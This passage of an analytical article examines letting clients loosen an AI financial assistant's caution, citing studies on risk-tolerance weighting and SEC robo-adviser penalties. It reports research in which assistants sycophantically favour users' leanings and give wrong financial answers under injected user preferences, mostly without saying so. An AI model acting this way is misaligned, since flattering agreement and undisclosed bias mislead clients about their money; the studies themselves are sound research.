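| Fewer questions | "Don't ask, just answer." | Guesses in place of missing facts | Learning the client's circumstances |
| More agreement | "Back me up on this." | More arguments for her plan, fewer against | Weighing alternatives and exercising judgment |
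| A riskier assumed profile | "Treat me as aggressive." | More stocks or riskier products | Fitting the recommendation to this client |
| More authority to act | "Trade without checking with me." | Trades that she has not reviewed | Justifying each trade and the series as a whole |

An assistant can drop a repeated disclaimer without changing its advice. Suppose it already knows about a user's withdrawals and has explained what a market fall would do to her savings. If she asks in April how to invest another $200, the answer "Put $80 in the stock fund and $120 in the bond fund" follows the earlier recommendation of 40% in stocks, with or without a reminder that markets can fall.

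Dropping a question is different because the assistant may have to assume the answer. Suppose it checks, for each portfolio, whether a user's savings would still cover ten years of withdrawals after a 40% fall in stocks. If it isn't allowed to ask how much she plans to withdraw, it might assume 4% of her savings a year, a common rule of thumb for retirees.

| 90% of $240,000 in stocks | The assistant asks | The assistant assumes 4% |
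|---|---|---|
| Yearly withdrawals | $20,000 | $9,600 |
| Savings left after the fall | $153,600 | $153,600 |
| Years of withdrawals covered | about 7.7 | 16 |
| Ten-year check | Fails | Passes |

The same check gives opposite results, and the approval in the last column is not based on her actual plans. No warning would fix this, because the assistant lacks the information to determine what to warn her about.

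General-purpose chatbots tend to guess at missing details even on their default settings. OpenAI wants its assistant to attempt most requests and mention that more information would help, unless the task is too ambiguous or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. That is sensible for a question about colleges in Rochester, where the assistant can assume New York and let the user correct it. US brokers are not allowed to fill gaps in a client's profile that way. Stating the assumption would at least let the 61-year-old correct the $9,600 figure, but an assistant she had told to be brief might leave it unstated.

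Assuming a riskier profile for the user can do similar damage, even if the assistant asks every question. The assistant might record the $20,000 correctly but give too much weight to the word "aggressive" when choosing a portfolio.

Giving an assistant more authority raises a different problem, because the user may not see a mistake until after the trade. OpenAI's root-level rules require the assistant to work within a scope the user has agreed to, including what it may spend and when it must stop for approval, and every scope must expire. In one example, an assistant asked to book a business trip first confirms the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget. The assistant may not exceed the agreed scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

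That protects the user from unauthorized trades, but she can still authorize unsuitable ones. If she authorized an assistant to keep 90% of her savings in stocks, she would start with $24,000 outside stocks, more than a year of withdrawals. After a 20% fall in stocks, the assistant would move $4,320 of that into stocks to restore the 90% share, leaving $19,680, slightly less than a year of withdrawals. The assistant would have followed her instruction exactly, but a registered firm that had recommended this arrangement would still have to show that it suited her.

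OpenAI notes that people who face constant confirmations for trivial actions may get used to approving everything, so asking her to confirm every step isn't enough. It might be better to let the assistant reinvest dividends on its own but require it to ask before reducing the money she needs for the next few years.

### What happens when an assistant agrees more

A sycophantic assistant favours agreement over accuracy or balance. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, which users can explicitly override. But OpenAI also promises that customization and personalization in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, and the user level is above it. It is unclear how the two statements apply to a standing instruction such as "always support my ideas". OpenAI may mean that its preset personalities must not override the rule, but that a user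 can do so by asking.

An agreeable assistant might push the 61-year-old further toward the risk she already wanted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that idea with 1,510 US adults, who each completed ten of 30 decision tasks. In one task, participants divided money between a risk-free savings account and a real investment fund, and would receive whatever their choice was worth a year later.

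Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, chat with an ordinary AI assistant for up to four minutes, or chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more agreeable version. Yet talking to the ordinary assistant brought the final choices of people with opposite initial leanings closer together. Without AI, the two groups' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices vary. The ordinary chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed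 had predicted the gap would widen.

The more agreeable assistant had no significant effect on the gap. In this experiment, extra agreement removed most of the correction that the ordinary assistant had provided, but it did not drive people to extremes. Losing that correction could be expensive for a client with an unsuitable plan.

The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, which suggests that tone mattered less than content and that letting users adjust warmth is safer than letting them adjust agreement. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the study did not vary flattery and arguments separately.

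Switching to another company's assistant would probably not avoid the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Anthropic and Google. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Participants showed little demand for still more agreement, however, and rated the more agreeable assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

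The narrower gap is not evidence of suitable advice, because clients in different circumstances often should make different choices. If a 30-year-old with a secure job leaned toward 90% in stocks and a retiree leaned toward 30%, an assistant that moved both toward 60% would narrow the gap but make both portfolios fit worse. The experiment is somewhat reassuring here, since the ordinary assistant made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. But suitability rarely has a single correct answer, and a firm owes suitable advice to each client, so a good average result would not excuse a bad recommendation to the 61-year-old.

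### Preferences that change the facts

In that experiment, the user's leaning affected which arguments the assistant chose. A user's leaning can also affect whether the assistant gets the facts right. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Writer, tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. The researchers then added invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed toward a wrong answer.

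On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% when the prompt included user preferences. Neutral details reduced it only to 83%, so irrelevant information alone does not explain the drop. When the user simply disputed the model's answer, accuracy stayed at 87% or higher. Most of the other models also lost more accuracy from the preferences than from being told they were wrong.

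The models' answers often gave no sign of the influence. About three-quarters of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not mention that the user's preferences had affected them. When the same kind of information arrived through a simulated memory lookup, the model's accuracy recovered to 79%, but only about a tenth of its remaining wrong answers mentioned the influence. A client would find such errors hard to spot, since she might have forgotten what the assistant had stored about her.

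Zhao and colleagues partly fixed the problem by having another model remove biased preferences before the main model saw them, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67%. A financial adviser could not simply copy this method, because advisers have to consider what the client wants. The 61-year-old's attitude to risk may properly influence how much she holds in stocks, but it should not change what the assistant tells her about a fund's fees or its losses in the last crash. One solution would be to have a model that cannot see her preferences look up the facts, and have the assistant use her preferences only when it forms its recommendation.

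The test was deliberately harsh because it used preferences written to contradict the right answer, whereas most clients' preferences have nothing to do with what a company reported in its accounts. The questions also came from financial analysis rather than personal advice, so the 49% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would recommend an unsuitable fund.

### Clients who choose the setting themselves

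In both studies, researchers decided how agreeable the assistant was or how much personal information it received. Neither study tracked what happened to the advice, or to clients' money, when real clients could adjust the assistant's caution.

Flattery could affect users who choose an agreeable assistant either less or more than it affects participants who are randomly assigned one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount an assistant's usual flattery, and that extra flattery affects them when they don't expect it. Their participants did not know that some of the assistants had instructions to be more agreeable. Someone who had selected "agree with me more" would know, and might discount the praise. But the people who choose such a setting may be the ones who most want reassurance about a risky plan, and an average across randomly assigned participants is weak evidence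 of how flattery would affect them.

The five changes would also need separate tests. A study that compared "high caution" with "low caution" might show that low caution led to worse portfolios, but not whether the cause was the missing warnings, the missing questions or the riskier profile. Firms would then not know which controls they could safely offer.

A brokerage could run a better test with clients who asked for less caution. It would grant one of the five changes to a random half of them, then compare the two halves on the questions the assistant asked, the portfolios it drafted and the trades the clients made. Because these are real clients, a human adviser would have to check each draft before the client saw it. This review would make the test safer but less realistic, since the adviser would catch some errors that an unsupervised assistant would have passed on.

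## Tests of how closely AI advice follows a client's stated risk tolerance

When the 61-year-old tells an assistant to treat her as an aggressive investor, it is much like changing her answer on a risk questionnaire. The effect on her portfolio depends on how much weight the assistant gives that answer. The change may do little harm if her age, savings and withdrawal date still determine most of the recommendation. But if her answer outweighs them, she has more or less chosen the portfolio herself, and a firm that recommends it to her will have trouble showing that it suits her.

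Researchers have measured how much weight AI advice gives to a client's stated risk tolerance by working out which facts about the client best predict the advice, and by changing only the client's risk answer to see how the advice changes.

### One answer outweighs the rest

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to invest for each one. The profiles included age, income, savings, debts, dependents, investment experience, time horizon and risk tolerance. The models chose from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained their choices.

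The researchers made the main facts about these invented clients almost unrelated to one another, so a 70-year-old was no more likely to be rich than a 30-year-old. In real life, older people tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell whether an adviser is reacting to a client's age or savings.

Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the AI's allocations from facts about the clients. It is hard to tell why a large language model chose a portfolio, but a surrogate shows how much each fact contributes to the surrogate's predictions. These contributions help explain the AI's choices only if the surrogate predicts them well. For GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, the surrogate explained about 88% of the variation in stock allocations between clients.

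To express the result as one number, Ross and Lo squared each fact's share of the predictive weight and added up the squares. Economists use the same formula to measure whether a few companies dominate a market. Here are two imaginary advisers who consider five facts:

| Fact about the client | Adviser A's weight | Adviser B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 80% | 20% |
| Time horizon | 10% | 20% |
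| Savings | 5% | 20% |
| Income | 5% | 20% |
| Age | 0% | 20% |
| Concentration index | 0.655 | 0.20 |

Adviser A's index is 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.655. An adviser who considered only risk tolerance would score 1, and the lowest possible score with five facts is 0.20.

GPT-4o scored 0.78 on the index for stocks, which is worse than Adviser A. Stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight, which alone accounts for almost all of that score. Ross and Lo put the weight on stated risk tolerance at 57–88% across most of the models, though their detailed results for stocks start slightly lower, at 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 55.3% for GPT-5.4. The newer models therefore spread the weight more widely, but stated risk tolerance still counted for more than all the client's other circumstances combined, and income contributed very little.

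A high index can be consistent with good advice. In GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client was saving for education accounted for 84% of the weight. One of the two products in that group was a college savings plan, which is of little use to other clients, so a good human adviser might well have scored just as high.

An earlier study of 32 language models also found that their advice gave most weight to risk tolerance and, according to Ross and Lo, treated this as broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo reply that suitability depends on a client's capacity to take risk as well as willingness, and that these models' advice depended almost entirely on willingness. That objection seems right for a client whose wishes and finances conflict. Such conflicts were probably more common among the invented clients than they are among real ones, though, because people who say they are aggressive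 investors can often afford the risk.

Ross and Lo go further and call a recommendation that rests on one dominant input "unsuitable by the legal standard that governs financial advice". The claim has some support, because a US broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the customer's whole profile. But the law doesn't set a weight for each item in the profile, and a surrogate that describes 1,000 recommendations together can't show that any particular client received an unsuitable portfolio. Ross and Lo also had no correct portfolio to compare with each answer. They argue, reasonably, that advisers can disagree about the right portfolio and still agree that it should depend on more than one fact.

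### Web search and newer models

Ross and Lo repeated the test and required each model to search the web first. (The models didn't search when it was optional.) Search had a mixed effect on the weight the models gave to risk tolerance. In GPT-4o's decisions about cash, the weight fell from 82% to 42%. In decisions about stocks, it fell from 55% to 51% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 53.5% to 62.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Search also led all the models to spread clients' money more widely, but the three GPT-5.4 versions gave different clients more similar portfolios than before.

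A later audit from Bond University in Australia is more encouraging. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for another 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon both had a very large effect on every model's choices, while income and the client's goal had smaller effects. If that holds for real conversations, an assistant that has been told the 61-year-old needs the money in three years should recommend less risk.

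The same audit found that the three models usually recommended the same portfolio as one another for only 73% of the client profiles. For a 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, a high income and 30 years to invest, the estimated chance of a 90% stock recommendation was 4% with GPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. A firm that changes the model behind its assistant could therefore change its clients' portfolios even if it keeps all other settings the same.

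Models' advice seems to reflect a client's finances less than their investment horizon. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, gave leading models in 21 countries the same portfolio problem and found that they did not account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from about 950 US adults and simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. The advice moved nearly everyone into diversified stock funds, built up their savings and reduced their stock holdings after age 45, broadly as economic theory recommends. But GPT-5.2 recommended a higher stock share when a prompt included a label such as "I am a man" than when an otherwise identical prompt said the writer was a woman, even though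 the label doesn't show how much money the person can afford to lose.

### The same person, asked twice

If an assistant relies heavily on one answer, the quality of that answer matters. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that people often answer risk questions differently when asked again.

The US government surveyed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, respondents chose one of four answers to describe how much financial risk they were willing to take, from "substantial" risks down to none. Among 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time. Most moved by one level, and only 7.5% moved by two or more.

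The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer hardly changed, which suggests that the crisis did not make everyone more cautious. In a smaller European study, people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Among the 171 people whose data Bakshi and colleagues used, 36% changed their rating by at least two points.

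The researchers then turned 800 of the US households into client profiles, each giving the household's 2007 age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, and one answer to the risk question. Seven models each advised every household twice, once with the household's 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table shows how much the recommended share in stocks changed, in percentage points.

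| Model | Average change, all households | Average change if the risk answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is much lower than the second because most households gave the same answer both times. The last column, which covers 200 of the households, shows that the models were fairly consistent when nothing changed, so the large movements came from changes in the clients' answers rather than randomness in the models.

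For clients aged 60 and over whose answer changed, the share held in stocks moved by an average of 29 percentage points. For the 61-year-old with $240,000, a change of that size would move about $70,000 into or out of stocks because she selected a different risk tolerance.

The 61-year-old's age would give her some protection. In a separate test, the researchers described 100 households to the models 11 times each, once for every answer from 0 to 10. At an answer of 10, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 but 55% for clients of 60 and over. If she held 55% in stocks and stocks fell 40%, she would have $187,200 left. That would cover about 9.4 years of withdrawals, compared with 7.7 years if she held 90% in stocks, but she needed ten in the earlier example. The profiles in the main test did not mention withdrawals, so age was the best indication the models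 had of when a client would need the money.

At the other end of the scale, when the risk-tolerance answer was 0, two of the models recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

A registered firm might try telling its assistant that it is a fiduciary and must act in the client's best interest. Bakshi and colleagues tested that wording on 100 of the households, and it made almost no difference to how far the advice moved. The wording evidently did not make the models rely less on the client's own description of herself.

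These movements don't by themselves show a breach of suitability. Two portfolios that differ by 10 points could both suit the same client, and a client who has really changed her mind should get different advice. The study recorded recommendations but not what clients did next, so it doesn't show that anyone lost money. It does show that a firm can't treat the answer as a settled fact about the client. The consistency checks that regulators recommend would miss many of these changes, because either answer may fit with the rest of the form at the time.

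### How far should the advice move?

Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how much of the movement was excessive. They borrowed their method from educational testing, which treats a pupil's score as a mix of ability and luck. A client's answer similarly mixes attitude with noise, so a careful adviser would discount it to allow for the noise.

The size of the discount depends on two numbers. The first is the answer's reliability (ρ), the share of the differences between people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude. The researchers estimated it from the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, which was 0.47. The second (R²) is the share of the differences between answers that an adviser could have predicted from the client's age, wealth and other facts, which was 0.21.

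Suppose the differences between people's answers add up to 100 units. Attitude accounts for 47 of them and noise for the other 53. The client's facts predict 21 units, and all 21 must belong to attitude, since by assumption the noise has nothing to do with the facts. That leaves 79 units the facts can't predict, of which 47 − 21 = 26 are attitude. When a client's answer differs from what her facts suggest, about a third of the difference is therefore likely to be real:

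λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

To use the discount, an adviser starts with the answer predicted from the client's facts and moves a third of the way toward the answer she gave. On a four-point scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), people like the 61-year-old might typically answer 2. If she answers 4, the best estimate of her attitude is 2 + 0.33 × (4 − 2), or about 2.7. If she answers 3 next year, the estimate falls to about 2.3.

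GPT-6.1 Sol moved its recommendation by about 27 points for each one-level change in the answer. With the discount, the recommendation would move by about 9 points.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A client's answer is her true attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to that attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to her age, wealth and other facts.
- The recommended stock share rises in a straight line as the answer and the facts change.
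- The correlation between the two interviews measures reliability, which means that people's real attitudes did not change in between.
- The researchers know how each model would respond to a client's true attitude.

The last assumption is the hardest to check, because a model might already be discounting the answer. Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers to the question were "very reliable", which should have made any model that was discounting them respond more strongly. Five of the seven models hardly changed. The two Claude models did respond more strongly, so they may have been applying a modest discount before. The researchers treated each model's response under that instruction as its response to true attitude, and found that the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have.

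The fourth assumption is doubtful too, because of the crisis. If some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real, the answers were more reliable than 0.47 suggests, and the models' reactions were less excessive. The researchers repeated the calculation for higher values:

| Assumed reliability of the answer (ρ) | Discount (λ) | How far the models moved, compared with the discounted amount |
|---|---|---|
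| 0.47 (US survey) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 (European study) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.80. Most of these models therefore probably overreact, but the factor of three is not settled. The calculation also compares each model only with its own way of converting risk attitude into a stock allocation, so a model that recommended far too much risk to everyone could pass.

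### A warning that overrides cautious clients

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues told it in a note that answers to the risk question were "not very reliable" and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later.

The note made the advice steadier. Four of the models cut their response to the answer by more than half, while GPT-6.1 Sol cut its response by less than a tenth. But the note also raised the average recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and lowered it by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients who gave the two riskiest answers. The models were moving everyone toward a generic middling portfolio, whereas the discount described above would move each client toward what her own circumstances suggest.

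A client with $50,000 who refuses all risk would have $2,000 in stocks at a 4% allocation and $11,000 at 22%. A 40% fall in stocks would cost her $800 in the first case and $4,400 in the second.

The client may have ticked the wrong box, in which case the higher figure could be closer to what she wanted. But if she meant her answer, the assistant has overridden it, and she has no way of knowing. Bakshi and colleagues point out that an adviser can't tell from one answer which kind of client she is. The law treats the two possible errors differently because, as in *Faber*, a client's wish for less risk limits what a firm may recommend. A firm would be in a weak legal position if its assistant raised that limit without telling her because risk questions are generally unreliable.

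A firm could apply the discount only to aggressive answers. It would then never push a cautious client into more stocks than she wanted, and would soften the effect of a setting such as "treat me as aggressive". But many clients who meant what they said and could afford the possible losses would get a more cautious portfolio than they wanted. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, which describes a comparison of human and AI advisers, warns investors and regulators not to "mistake caution for suitability".

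Whether asking more questions improves the advice depends on the questions. The researchers added the European participants' answers to three questions about how likely they were to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. Most models then changed their portfolios less when the risk rating changed. But they also gave different people more similar portfolios, so most models' advice was no steadier relative to how much it varied between clients. Average stock holdings also fell by 6 to 12 points.

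Those items asked about particular products and did not measure the same attitude three times. A set of questions that did could work better. By a standard formula, three such questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of (3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or about 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues did not test such a set.

### One clarifying question

Asking the client was the most effective remedy. The researchers gave each of 200 US households from the sample a previous answer, its real one from 2007, and a current answer. In one version, the two answers matched. In another, the current answer was one level higher or lower, but the client explained when asked that she had misunderstood the statements and her old answer still held. In a third, she gave the same new answer and said that she had changed her mind deliberately.

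A good adviser should leave the portfolio alone after the misunderstanding and change it after the deliberate decision. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the recommended stock share across the seven models.

| What the model was given | Movement after a mistake the client corrects | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Today's answer, with no follow-up | 33.5 | 33.2 |
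| Today's answer and the note about unreliability | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Without the clarifying question, a model can't distinguish the two clients, so the note halves its reaction to both. The question removes nearly all of the unwanted movement while preserving the response to a real change. For clients who had previously refused all risk, it cuts unwanted movement from about 40 points to less than one.

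The models did almost as well when a single prompt contained both the question and the reply, so the benefit came from the information and did not require a conversation. A firm could ask the question in a pop-up box and pass the reply to the model.

The test was easier than advising a real client. The researchers wrote the question themselves, so the results don't show whether an assistant would ask it unprompted. They also wrote clear replies, such as "I misunderstood the statements." A real client might say "I don't know, whatever you think is best", or avoid admitting a mistake by insisting that she meant the new answer. Ross and Lo cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which AI advisers drew out people's preferences about as well as humans did, but gave poor advice when they misread those preferences.

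A setting that stops follow-up questions would disable this remedy. The 61-year-old could turn on "treat me as aggressive" by accident, or in a good mood after a market rally, and an assistant configured not to ask follow-up questions would act on it immediately. If a firm offers such a setting at all, it should still let the assistant ask about a changed risk answer.

The clarifying question also addresses only half of her problem. Suppose the assistant asks whether she really wants to be treated as aggressive, and she confirms that she does. In the test, the researchers wanted models to respond to that confirmation by moving her into more stocks, and on average the models moved slightly further with a confirmation than without one. Her reply establishes that she is willing to take the risk, but the firm would still have to check whether she can afford it.

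### When the client has not said

If a client doesn't state her risk tolerance, the model may assume one. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models fill in an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times each, as if they were investors. With no further instructions, GPT-4o came out as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 came out as moderate. Gemini was the most consistent and GPT-4o the least.

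All three models date from 2024 and answered as investors rather than advisers, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current assistant would recommend. The study's results from giving the models characters to play are more useful. On the questionnaire's risk scale, "risk-averse" investors scored between 9 and 11 on average and "risk-seeking" ones between 34 and 39. The labels also changed answers unrelated to attitude. GPT-4o gave risk-seeking investors a longer time horizon than risk-averse ones, while Gemini gave them a much shorter one.

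If assistants do something similar with clients, one told to "treat me as aggressive" could assume that the 61-year-old has decades to invest. She would have trouble noticing the mistake, because she never said when she would withdraw the money. An assistant that had asked for her withdrawal date would not have to assume one.

### Would a human adviser do better?

*From Humans to Algorithms* (Rumpf, Haliassos and two co-authors, 2026) compared one language model with professional and lay advisers. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the model's advice responded to clients' stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the humans' advice did. Choukhmane and colleagues add that the model's recommendations contained a good deal of randomness.

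This could mean that humans weigh the rest of the client's circumstances, as the suitability rules require, or that they aren't paying much attention to the client. An earlier experiment by the same team supports both explanations. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and lay people how much various imaginary investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups took the investors' characteristics into account roughly as theory prescribes, and professionals tended to do so more. But the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. Bakshi and colleagues also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

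The factor of three doesn't show that humans give more suitable advice, and Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that AI models advise worse than people. An adviser who recommends 60% in stocks to everybody would ignore a client's careless answer, but also everything else about her. The difference still matters for response settings. If a client asks to be treated as an aggressive investor, an AI model may change its advice a lot, whereas a human adviser will probably change it only a little. The firm can't count on the model's judgment to limit the change.

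Firms can at least measure this before they offer the setting. The main audit and its checks cost Bakshi and colleagues about $98 in fees. They suggest that firms run the audit on their own returning clients and report in their suitability assessments how far a second answer to the risk question could shift the advice. They don't claim that current rules require this.

A firm could also run the test in reverse, keeping the stated risk tolerance fixed and changing the client's finances. It might describe two 61-year-olds who both ask to be treated as aggressive investors. One needs $20,000 a year from the portfolio starting at age 64, and the other has a generous pension and no plans for the money. If the assistant recommends nearly the same portfolio to both, it is following the risk setting and ignoring their finances, and the firm should not let clients use the setting until the problem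 is fixed.

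## Firms that answer for their software: from robo-adviser penalties to language models

A registered firm that skips such a test is still responsible if its software then gives clients unsuitable portfolios. Between 2018 and 2023, the SEC penalized Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment for how they ran and described their robo-advisers. Betterment's software didn't activate a feature that some clients had switched on.

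### Wealthfront's promise to monitor every account

Regulators penalized both Wealthfront and Betterment over tax-loss harvesting, in which a program sells an investment that has fallen in value and replaces it with a similar one. The client can then set the loss against taxable gains. Suppose she paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. Selling it gives her a $2,000 loss, which saves her $300 if she has $2,000 of gains taxed at 15%. But if she buys the same fund within 30 days, US tax rules treat the sale as a "wash sale", and she can't use the loss yet.

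According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront told clients from October 2012 to mid-May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale, but its software did not do this. Wash sales could happen when the program rebalanced a portfolio or when a client directed a trade, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the feature. The damage was limited, since wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016.

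The SEC found that Wealthfront had violated the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act, and faulted it for having no written procedures to check that its description of the feature matched what the software did. Wealthfront had to send every client a copy of the order and paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated conduct, such as paying bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals without making the required disclosures.

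Some of those wash sales may have resulted from clients' own trades, but Wealthfront's statement was still untrue. A firm with an AI assistant could make the same mistake by advertising that the assistant "checks every recommendation against your finances" and then letting users turn off the questions that the check depends on. The statement would be misleading for everyone who turned them off.

### Betterment's clients and the switch that did nothing

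Betterment's clients had to enable tax-loss harvesting themselves through the firm's website or app. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three separate problems that arose after they did.

In January 2016, Betterment began scanning each client's account for tax losses to harvest every other trading day instead of daily, because of constraints on trading volume. It did not tell clients, and some of its marketing still described daily scans in 2019. It also told clients by email that the feature worked "automatically, every day". From September 2017, clients could combine Betterment's own portfolio with one designed by another manager, but the program then harvested fewer losses to avoid tax problems between the two. Betterment didn't disclose this until January 2019. Two coding errors also turned the feature off for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on.

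| Problem | Clients or accounts that lost out | Total tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every other day | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | about $76 |
| Limits on combined portfolios | at least 3,200 | $1.0 million | about $310 |
| Coding errors | at least 700 | $1.1 million | about $1,570 |

The coding errors affected the fewest people but cost each of them about 20 times as much as the slower scans did. They lasted more than two years, and Betterment discovered both only after someone outside the firm asked about missing harvests. A client whose "cautious" setting had silently failed would be no better able to notice, because she would still see "cautious" in the menu and could not easily tell whether it had changed the advice.

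The SEC again relied on the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions and its rules on written procedures. In 2017, Betterment adopted a policy requiring its compliance staff to consider whether software changes made its disclosures inaccurate, but until 2021 it lacked adequate procedures for getting engineers and compliance staff to talk to each other. The SEC also found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing its contract without notifying clients. One change, in July 2018, disclaimed liability for failing to harvest particular losses.

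The SEC's record-keeping finding against Betterment is more directly relevant to response settings. The SEC found that clients' online selections were written agreements that Betterment had to keep. When SEC staff asked which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting at certain times, Betterment could not tell them. A client's choice of an "aggressive" setting also affects the advisory service she receives, so an adviser should expect the SEC to treat that choice as a written agreement too. Whether a choice of shorter answers would count as an agreement is less clear.

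Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which would go to affected clients. Betterment points out that it charged nothing extra for the feature and estimates that it has saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes. Even so, the penalty was more than twice the roughly $4 million in benefits that clients had lost.

### Schwab's cash

Schwab paid far more, because its software followed the firm's wishes rather than what clients had reason to expect. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a disciplined method determined how much of their portfolios to hold in cash. Its internal analyses showed that its cash allocations would earn clients less under most market conditions.

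Schwab did not charge an advisory fee for the service. It earned money by moving the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out at higher interest than it paid clients. For a client with $240,000, of which 10% was in cash, an interest gap of two percentage points would bring in $480 a year. That is equivalent to a fee of 0.2% on the whole portfolio, but it would not appear on any bill. (These figures are hypothetical.)

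The SEC charged three Schwab subsidiaries under the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions, and they agreed to pay $187 million. Six days before the SEC announced the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action by clients over the same service, which accused Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022).

The case suggests that a cautious setting is not always the safe one for a firm to encourage. If a more cautious setting moves a client into cash on which the firm earns interest, the firm profits from her caution. An adviser that offers such a setting should compare its revenue at each level and disclose any conflict. It also needs a reason for holding the cash that would still be valid if the firm earned nothing from it.

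None of these three cases decided whether a client's own setting excuses unsuitable advice. The SEC's findings concerned misleading disclosures, conflicts of interest, records and compliance procedures, and all three firms settled. If Wealthfront had accurately described which trades it monitored, the SEC would have had no false statement about wash sales to penalize. Accurate disclosure can't excuse an unsuitable recommendation, however, so *Stein* is still more useful for cases where a client asks for more risk. The robo-adviser orders are more useful on how a firm must run a setting once it offers one. The setting has to work as described, and the firm has to be able to show who used it and when.

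### What FINRA and the SEC require of language models

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) made clear that existing rules apply to brokerage firms that use large language models, and it created no new requirements. The rules apply whether a firm builds a tool itself or uses someone else's, including AI features embedded in software the firm already has. FINRA told firms to evaluate such tools before deploying them. Its standards for communications with the public apply equally to text written by a person or generated by a machine.

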